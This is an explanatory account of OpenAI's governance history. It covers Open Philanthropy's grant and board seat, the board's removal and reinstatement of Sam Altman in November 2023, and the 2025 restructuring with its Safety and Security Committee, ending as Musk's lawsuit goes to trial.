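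OpenAI mentioned Toner's time at Open Philanthropy when it appointed her, and Altman praised her emphasis on safety (OpenAI, 2021). She was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which got nearly all its early money from Open Philanthropy. Her link to the movement therefore came from her career and her employer's funding, while McCauley's came from helping to govern one of its main charities. Neither woman represented a donor on the board, and both had the same duty to the nonprofit's mission as Hurd, a former Republican congressman whom OpenAI had appointed four months before Toner for his knowledge of public policy (OpenAI, 2021).

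At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, two of whom, McCauley and Toner, had clear ties to effective altruism. Reid Hoffman left to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, left the same month, and Hurd left later while running for president. OpenAI did not replace them, so McCauley and Toner's share of the votes rose from two-ninths to a third, though the movement had gained no seats. A majority of the full board now required four votes instead of five, and in November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman.

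Some people in the AI safety community think that $30 million was a fair price for influence over a company that became so important, and that the movement's funders should have fought to keep a director on the board. But the grant gave them little leverage after Open Philanthropy paid the last instalment, because it had nothing further to withhold and the board could choose whom it liked.

### Did the grant speed up the race?

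Others in the same community believe the grant did harm. They argue that Open Philanthropy's money or reputation helped OpenAI reach important results sooner, and that competitors then hurried to catch up, as they did after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In their view, this left safety researchers with less time to prepare, and the board seat could not make up for that loss.

Few people dispute that ChatGPT led rivals to move faster, but people disagree about whether the grant made ChatGPT arrive sooner and what Karnofsky achieved in return for the grant.

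Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, defended it on the movement's online forum after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". OpenAI had started in 2015, before the grant was made. He claimed that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner and created its for-profit company earlier, which would mean that Open Philanthropy delayed the arrival of investors' money. He hoped that taking part had slowed things down and doubted that it had sped them up.

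OpenAI received most of the $133.2 million in the three and a quarter years before it created OpenAI LP, or about $40 million a year. At that rate, the grant was worth roughly nine months of funding. Without it, OpenAI might have raised private money about nine months earlier, or gone through the same period with fewer researchers and less computing power.

Which of these is more plausible depends on whether investors would have put money in during 2018. Khosla's experience suggests that many would not have. Even in 2019, his $50 million investment was twice his largest first investment in 40 years, and he sent his fund's backers a letter apologising for how foolhardy it looked. But Reid Hoffman stepped in within months when Musk stopped paying, and he might have done so again.

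One critic of Moskovitz's argument compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a spectacular model. With the $103 million that other donors gave, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^103, or about 64%. Another $30 million raises it to about 74%. But if $1 billion was coming anyway, success was already almost certain and the grant added next to nothing. The figures are invented, but they show that the two sides disagree mainly about what other money was available. A defender of the grant replied that OpenAI needed only $30 million to replace it, not $1 billion, and could have raised that at any valuation or, in theory, drawn on its founders' pledges. Later testimony about Musk's missing payments makes those pledges look much less dependable than they did in that exchange.

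OpenAI may have gained an endorsement as well as money. A month after the announcement, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that a laboratory with $1 billion in pledges had little use for $30 million, so it must have wanted the endorsement of the movement's main funder. By his count the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he worried that people deciding where to work or give would assume the experts approved of OpenAI. Commenters objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that nobody seemed to be treating the grant as an endorsement. One also pointed out that pledges are not cash in the bank, which turned out to be right. Hoffman answered that if the money did matter to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that he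 thought increased the danger.

Open Philanthropy's grant either paid for much of OpenAI's work, or paid for very little of it and added to OpenAI's reputation. Either way, the grant is hard to defend for anyone who thinks OpenAI made the world less safe. The objection is weaker for anyone undecided about OpenAI, because a more safety-minded OpenAI might have been worth some acceleration of AI development.

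Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, though he did not treat that as decisive. He saw the board seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that influence on a board is always difficult to prove. One forum user recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to improvements that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Outsiders can see the possible drawbacks in every new model, but without public examples they have to take the benefits largely on trust.

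The same charge against Anthropic's early backers requires a different comparison. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic early in 2021. Much of its early money came from investors who worried about AI, including Moskovitz and later FTX. Unlike Moskovitz with OpenAI, these investors cannot argue that the company already existed. But the founders were well-known researchers who might have found ordinary investors. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have kept improving its models.

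Anthropic's supporters say that a careful developer has to build frontier models to study them and to influence the rest of the industry. Altman had made a similar case to Musk before OpenAI existed. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, signed by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes an email in which he wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, saying that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one himself. Each founder may have been sincere, and even right about the developer he distrusted, but the number of competitors kept growing. Anthropic showed some restraint at first, keeping an early version of Claude from the public in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March.

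## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four had lost or agreed to give up their seats. The four gave way because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, without having been outvoted or faulted by a court.

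### Four votes out of six

Altman sat on the board with Greg Brockman, the chairman; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and three outside directors. The outside directors were Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

The bylaws of OpenAI's nonprofit, in force since January 2016, let a majority of the directors remove another director by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. Delaware's default rule would have required every director, including Altman, to consent to a removal made without a meeting. The board could also dismiss a chief executive under its ordinary powers. Four directors could therefore remove Altman as both chief executive and director before he knew they were discussing it.

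D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner voted to remove Altman, which required all four votes. McCauley and Toner, the two directors with clear ties to effective altruism, could not have removed him without both D'Angelo and Sutskever.

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had thought it unfeasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". If the three directors who left earlier in 2023 had stayed and backed Altman, he would have won the vote five to four.

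Altman learned of the board's decision to remove him on a video call, five to ten minutes before it took effect. Sutskever told Brockman within the next half hour. The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, but they expected him to stay at the company and report to the new chief executive, Mira Murati, who had been chief technology officer. Brockman quit the same day. Three senior researchers also left, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

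### What the board told the public

OpenAI's announcement (2023) gave one reason for the dismissal. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement named the four remaining directors, so readers could work out who had voted for the removal.

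The board's announcement gave no example of anything misleading that Altman had told the directors. It also left out that senior executives had complained about him and that Sutskever had set out the complaints in a long memo. An internal memo to staff ruled out "malfeasance" as the cause without identifying any other misconduct.

Press reports soon linked the dismissal to Q*, a research project on mathematical reasoning that had supposedly alarmed some staff. Emmett Shear, who became interim chief executive that Sunday, said the board had not dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Nearly four months later, 9to5Mac's *Sam Altman officially rejoins the OpenAI board after internal review* (2024) still called the reason a mystery.

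### How the staff and Microsoft reversed the decision

Many employees had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares from employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. At that price, a 0.01 percent stake was worth $8.6 million on paper. Staff at a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so a sale like this may be their only chance for years to turn them into cash.

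The three outside directors held no equity, so they could vote without thinking of their own fortunes. But they needed the cooperation of people who did have fortunes to lose. (Sutskever owned a stake too, and testified that he was not worried about losing it.)

On Saturday, investors including Thrive and Microsoft pressed for Altman's return. Altman worked on his comeback from his house in San Francisco, helped by a communications consultant and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. He insisted that the directors who had voted against him resign. They agreed in principle but let a deadline pass without resigning.

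Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati was planning to rehire them both, but the board replaced her with Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Two other technology executives had reportedly turned down the job. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, and dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

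Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, as Fortune (2024) notes, but had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. It then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group and assured their colleagues that there would be jobs for them too. Employees would give up much less by moving together to an employer with plenty of money and computing power than by resigning alone, so the board had to take their threat to leave seriously. The offer also protected Microsoft, which would keep the people it depended on even if OpenAI collapsed.

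On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. In the end, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed it.

The number of signatures on the employee letter probably overstates how many employees had independently concluded that the board was wrong. Once most of a team has signed, signing carries little risk, while refusing may be awkward if the former boss returns. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Others may have signed to protect the share sale or their workplace. The directors could not tell which employees had signed reluctantly, and the threat to resign was effective regardless.

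Sutskever signed the letter and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. He later testified at trial that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority without him, with three of the four remaining votes, and could legally have kept Altman out indefinitely.

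If they had done so, they might soon have controlled a company with hardly any staff. The researchers would have continued their work under Altman at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal.

| Period | Directors | Votes for a majority | Directors with clear EA ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | 4 of 6 | 2 |
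| During the crisis | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | 3 of 4 | 2 |
| From late November 2023 | Bret Taylor, Larry Summers, D'Angelo | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| From March 2024 | The same three, with Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo | 4 of 7 | 0 |

Taylor, the new chairman, had been joint chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Summers was a former US Treasury secretary. Investors had put Taylor on a list of possible directors during the weekend.

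The departing directors won concessions in exchange for their resignations. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. At the end of the month, Altman and Taylor told employees that Microsoft had gained a non-voting observer, and Altman added that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. The share sale also went ahead.

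Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The three directors who joined in March 2024 had run or advised large organisations, including the Gates Foundation, Sony and the grocery delivery company Instacart.

### The case that the board had stopped trusting Altman

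Toner gave the first detailed account from inside the old board in a podcast interview in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) led with her complaint that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots as evidence that he lied and manipulated people.

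Someone outside the group that dismissed him has supported at least one of these complaints. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness either, since she works for Elon Musk, the plaintiff in that trial, and has four children with him.

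Much of the other evidence goes back to Sutskever's memo. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarises an article that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker that April. They had seen memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, and described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to the magazine, the dossier that Sutskever and others compiled was about 70 pages long. In his deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo on Altman and a similar but separate one on Brockman, which may explain the difference.

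Sutskever testified that the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for the memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in an email that would disappear after reading, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

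Accounts differ on how long he spent gathering evidence. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that he told the court he had done so for a year, but in the deposition, the year referred to how long he had been considering Altman's removal.

The memo's sourcing was a serious weakness. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had checked very little of what she told him. He heard one claim, about Altman's previous job running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, from Murati, who had heard it from OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked the chief operating officer about it. The memo suggested that directors talk to several named employees, but as far as Sutskever knew, nobody on the board had discussed doing so. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

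Murati's testimony supports part of the memo. In a recording played at the trial, she said Altman told different people opposite things, was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others. But she also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and that after the dismissal she pressed the directors to justify it more fully. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

Fortune (2025), drawing on reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, quotes Mira Murati telling staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Someone could consistently think that a chief executive is untrustworthy and that removing him overnight would be worse than keeping him. Many of the employees who signed the letter calling for Altman's return may have thought something similar.

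McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", including complaints from senior leaders and Altman's lies and resistance to oversight. She had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but the structure relied on managers to keep the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, and said that one starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his own worries.

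### What OpenAI's review found, and what Altman says

In December 2023, a committee of Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the investigation Altman had accepted. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. It concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, and was not caused by concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

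WilmerHale found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive it could also lawfully keep. The review therefore did not settle whether the directors had made a good decision.

The new board said it had full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat. Taylor told reporters that trust had broken down between the old board and both Altman and Brockman, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

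OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the law firm weighed particular accusations. The New Yorker reported that there was no written report. Altman said that new directors had received oral briefings, which someone involved disputed. The two directors who oversaw the review also owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, who would have had reason to complain, testified that he knew of nothing to make him doubt their independence.

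Altman denies being dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury in May 2026. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so," Bloomberg reports. He acknowledged that he had heard people call him deceptive.

Most of the sworn testimony comes from Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used statements by Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but it ruled on Musk's claims, not on whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

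Several witnesses also had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats over the decision they were defending. Murati and Sutskever had each founded an AI company since leaving OpenAI. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, though, so damaging the company would have cost him money.

### Did effective altruists remove him?

The rival explanation is that two directors close to effective altruism removed Altman because they feared what he was building. At Sutskever's deposition, one of OpenAI's lawyers asked him about Toner's ties to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky.

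She also asked about an article Toner had published in October 2023. Sutskever recalled that it praised Anthropic, and he thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had talked to Altman about asking Toner to leave the board and had at one point supported the idea. This suggests that Toner may also have been motivated by a wish to keep her seat. Sutskever's support for her removal also makes a long-standing alliance between them less likely. He testified that he had rarely dealt with her in 2023 before he raised his concerns about Altman.

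The strongest evidence for the theory comes from the weekend after the dismissal. Sutskever testified that the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other. He opposed the idea, but said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and recalled Toner as the most supportive. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call, Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

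A board that trusted Anthropic's approach to safety might well have wanted this merger. But the directors were also urgently looking for someone to run a company whose staff were in revolt, and Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI from having worked there. If the directors had planned all along to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would presumably have asked Anthropic before they dismissed Altman.

Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The remark made her sound like a zealot to people who had spent years building OpenAI, but it was less strange legally, because the directors' duty was to the mission and not to the survival of the business. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances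 in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

The theory fits the events before the vote less well. Sutskever, who had no known tie to the movement, took his complaints to Toner. D'Angelo probably asked for the memo. He is not known as a member of the movement, although he sat on the board of Dustin Moskovitz's software company. Murati, who has no known tie, supplied most of the memo's material. Altman, Brockman, Nadella, Taylor and Summers have no known ties either, so nearly everyone who brought Altman back was outside the movement.

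Sutskever did not belong to the effective altruism movement, but he shared its fear about AI. Hao quotes him saying that he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", and at the trial he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI". Fear about AI may therefore have contributed to the dismissal even if the movement itself contributed little.

The two explanations also overlap, because the directors thought Altman had misrepresented some safety matters. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, assumed the allegation was true and testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever, whose memo covered the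 same episode, admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not cause the removal can be reconciled with Toner's complaint about safety processes, because a director can distrust what a chief executive says about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. McCauley expected the stakes for AI safety to get "a lot higher", which would make unreliable information from the chief executive more dangerous over time. People who expect AI to transform the world have a particular reason to worry about such information, but any nonprofit board would need accurate information to oversee a company.

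On the available evidence, loss of trust in Altman explains the board's decision better than effective altruism does. The movement may have influenced how much damage to the company McCauley and Toner were prepared to risk, but their votes alone can't show that, because Sutskever and D'Angelo voted the same way.

### Could the board have handled it better?

WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting too quickly, without warning key partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. According to WilmerHale's review, the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

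The board's failure to explain the dismissal publicly looks like its most avoidable mistake. The directors could have said on the first day that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, or that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of the start-up fund. Neither complaint would have exposed a confidential source. Executives' accounts of his behaviour were harder to publish, especially since the main source, Mira Murati, was now interim chief executive. Employees might still have found the first two complaints too minor to justify the dismissal, particularly the one about ChatGPT, which had made OpenAI famous. But Murati was asking for reasons, and a fuller answer might have kept at least some senior staff neutral.

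Talking to Microsoft before dismissing Altman would have been risky. If Nadella had promised to stay neutral for a week, employees would have had no ready alternative to OpenAI. But he might also have warned Altman, whom he openly backed after the dismissal. Altman would then have needed to change only one director's mind to split the board three to three. The bylaw that let four directors remove Altman would also have let him, Brockman and any two others remove Toner, whose departure Sutskever had recently supported. The directors had good reason to keep the plan secret from Altman, but secrecy also kept them from learning how the staff would react.

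A proper inquiry before the vote would have had the same problem, because investigators would have had to interview people loyal to Altman. But it would have tested the second-hand claims in the memo and given the board findings to show employees and investors. If the inquiry had cleared him of the worst accusations, the directors might have decided to keep him. Waiting until the share sale had closed would have been simpler. Employees who had sold shares would have had less to lose, though many would still have owned some and wanted Altman back.

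The board also needed a successor whom employees would follow. Murati was the natural choice, and her support might have mattered more than any public statement. The directors had her screenshots, but she did not want Altman to go, and within two days she was trying to rehire him. With better preparation, the directors could have learned this before the vote, and might then have looked for another successor or settled for limits on Altman's power. But preparation probably would not have kept Microsoft from hiring anyone who left.

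## OpenAI's restructuring and the legal fights over it, 2024 to 2026

The deal that ended the crisis of November 2023 replaced most of OpenAI's directors but left the nonprofit in control of the business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. After a long review by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI settled in October 2025 for a structure in which the nonprofit chooses the company's directors and can stop a release on safety grounds. Under it, investors hold ordinary shares with no limit on their profits.

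### The first plan and its reversal

Under the December 2024 plan, a new public benefit corporation would have run OpenAI's business. The nonprofit would have owned a minority of the shares, with no special rights, and hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI had not committed to making the old mission the new company's stated public benefit, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). One of its four authors, Page Hedley, worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

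Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review on 9 October 2024, when news of the plan came out. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Both had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that holds charitable assets in California.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. In April, Not For Private Gain had sent both offices its open letter opposing the first plan, and it wrote again on 12 May to object to the revised one. Musk was also suing OpenAI by then. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much each pressure mattered, but the attorneys general could both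 sue and offer OpenAI a promise not to object.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding in which it agreed not to object as long as OpenAI's information was accurate and complete. Neither attorney general formally approved the deal, and Bonta kept all of his other legal rights, so he can still go to court (California Attorney General, 2025).

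| | Capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Ran it directly | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can remove them |
| Duty on safety decisions | Mission first | At best, balance mission and profit | Mission only |
| Duty on other decisions | Mission first | At best, balance mission and profit | Balance mission and profit |
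| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% by press reports, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion of stock | 26% of the stock, plus a warrant |
| Special role in governing AGI | Yes | No | No |

### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation's control comes from a class of shares called Class N common stock. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, it alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and its board can remove any director at any time. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, to sell itself or its main assets, or to issue more Class N shares. It needs the same consent to create new stock that can vote for directors, with an exception for some shares of another class.

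The Foundation's ordinary shares give it much less power. When the restructuring was completed, it held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If ordinary shareholders elected the directors, the other owners could outvote the Foundation by almost three to one on every seat.

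The Foundation's 26% stake has also shrunk since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Stephan's *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf* (2026). If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, that round alone would have cut its stake to between 22% and 23%, depending on whether the valuation included the new money. The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors even if its stake fell to 1%.

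The Foundation shares the power to remove directors with the company's shareholders. Under the certificate of incorporation, shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power to remove directors they consider too committed to the mission.

Given the shareholdings at completion, the other owners would have found the removal difficult. They held 74% of the shares and needed 66.7% of the vote. Assuming one vote per share, and that the Foundation voted against the removal, the owners of nine-tenths of those other shares would have had to vote for it. Microsoft could have stopped it by abstaining, because the remaining owners held only 47%. The Foundation's ability to resist weakens as its stake falls. If it held 22.5%, the votes of 86% of the other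 shares would be enough, and if it held 10%, about three-quarters would be.

Even if investors voted a director out, they would gain little at first, because the Foundation would appoint the replacement. But directors may be more careful not to annoy shareholders who can dismiss them.

The same special rights protect whoever is in charge. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid by Musk. Not For Private Gain, which cites that report, points out that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal to the company, their power over appointments would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft and would not help the mission.

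### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee gives the Foundation its most direct power over what the company does. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the company's, and it oversees how all of OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under California's memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

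OpenAI's certificate also requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the mission against shareholders' returns. In the earlier example of a company that could earn $2 billion by skipping six months of tests, the directors would have to ignore the $2 billion.

The directors could still decide to release the model early. A director might sincerely believe that the public would benefit from having it sooner, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of a less careful rival to influence how AI develops. The OpenAI Charter commits the company to working at the cutting edge. The rule removes one reason for taking a risk but leaves others, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason decided the vote.

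Much also depends on what counts as safety and security. The term plainly covers a decision about whether to withhold a model that helps hackers, but not one about whether to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Lobbying falls outside the rule as the documents describe it, which Not For Private Gain criticizes because a company can affect public safety by opposing a law. It is unclear whether the rule covers how much computing power to devote to safety research. The memorandum partly settles the question by applying the rule to everything the committee does, but it defines the committee's powers by reference to a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI had not published when the restructuring closed.

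The committee's resources are unclear too. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, and they depend on those employees for most of what they know. The old board had the same difficulty with Altman. The conditions help a little, because the committee's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive everything the company's directors receive. Not For Private Gain also asked OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts.

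### Two boards with mostly the same people

In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. The same people, except Kolter, made up the board of OpenAI Group. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

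OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way to avoid "fragmented governance". But the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors belongs mostly to those same directors. If the company's board approved an unsafe product to meet a revenue target, the same seven people would have to decide, as directors of the Foundation, whether to remove themselves. California requires them to have annual training on their two sets of duties, and the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide that training.

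Both states also gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who served only on its board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Until then, Kolter had been the only director who served solely on the Foundation's board, so every other member of the committee had to be a director of the company too.

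Christiano's appointment fits Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who aren't on the company's board. Under California's slightly different wording, "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. Read strictly, this would require one of the seven to leave the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation said his appointment built on the commitments to the attorneys general, but did not say that it fulfilled California's condition.

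He also still works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. He will stay out of its work involving OpenAI and all of its model evaluations, so his role at the Foundation means the government loses some of his expertise.

The OpenAI Foundation has also appointed two people to both its own board and the company's: David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. If none of the original directors has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit on the company's board.

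### What the nonprofit gave up

The end of the profit caps was the largest financial change. Investors now keep the returns above the caps, which would once have gone to the nonprofit. In exchange, the Foundation got its 26% stake and a warrant, which gives it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether this was a fair trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Giving up the caps costs the nonprofit most if AGI produces enormous profits, which is the future its founders had in mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. Outsiders can't check either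 claim, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of the later caps or how many shares the warrant could bring.

The warrant could also affect safety decisions. It gives the nonprofit a large bonus if the share price multiplies within 15 years, and so a reason to prefer faster development. The nonprofit's board appoints the committee that decides whether to slow down.

OpenAI had also promised that its nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could in theory have kept AGI off the market. The new terms drop that exclusion, although Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends when AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). Not For Private Gain said investors in a future stock market listing were unlikely to have accepted the old arrangement, but called its end a "poignant loss".

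OpenAI agreed to publish its Charter as the set of principles by which it will pursue the mission, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. A lawyer in Jennings's office described this as one of the key concessions. But the promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't legally bind the company. OpenAI's later statement of principles omits the promise, which suggests that the concession may not be worth much.

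Critics disagreed about the overall result. Not For Private Gain called it contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, which counts against this, but he was back within five days. Weissman's claim is more convincing as a prediction of how the current directors will behave than as a description of their powers, which are real and in some respects clearer than before.

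### Musk v. Altman

While the attorneys general negotiated, Elon Musk was asking a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had accepted $38 million from him for a charity and then turned the charity into a for-profit business without his knowledge.

The two main claims that reached trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Someone who accepts money for a particular charitable purpose may have to use it for that purpose, and Musk argued that OpenAI had accepted his money on those terms. He also argued that the defendants had profited at his expense and should hand over the gains, and he accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach of trust.

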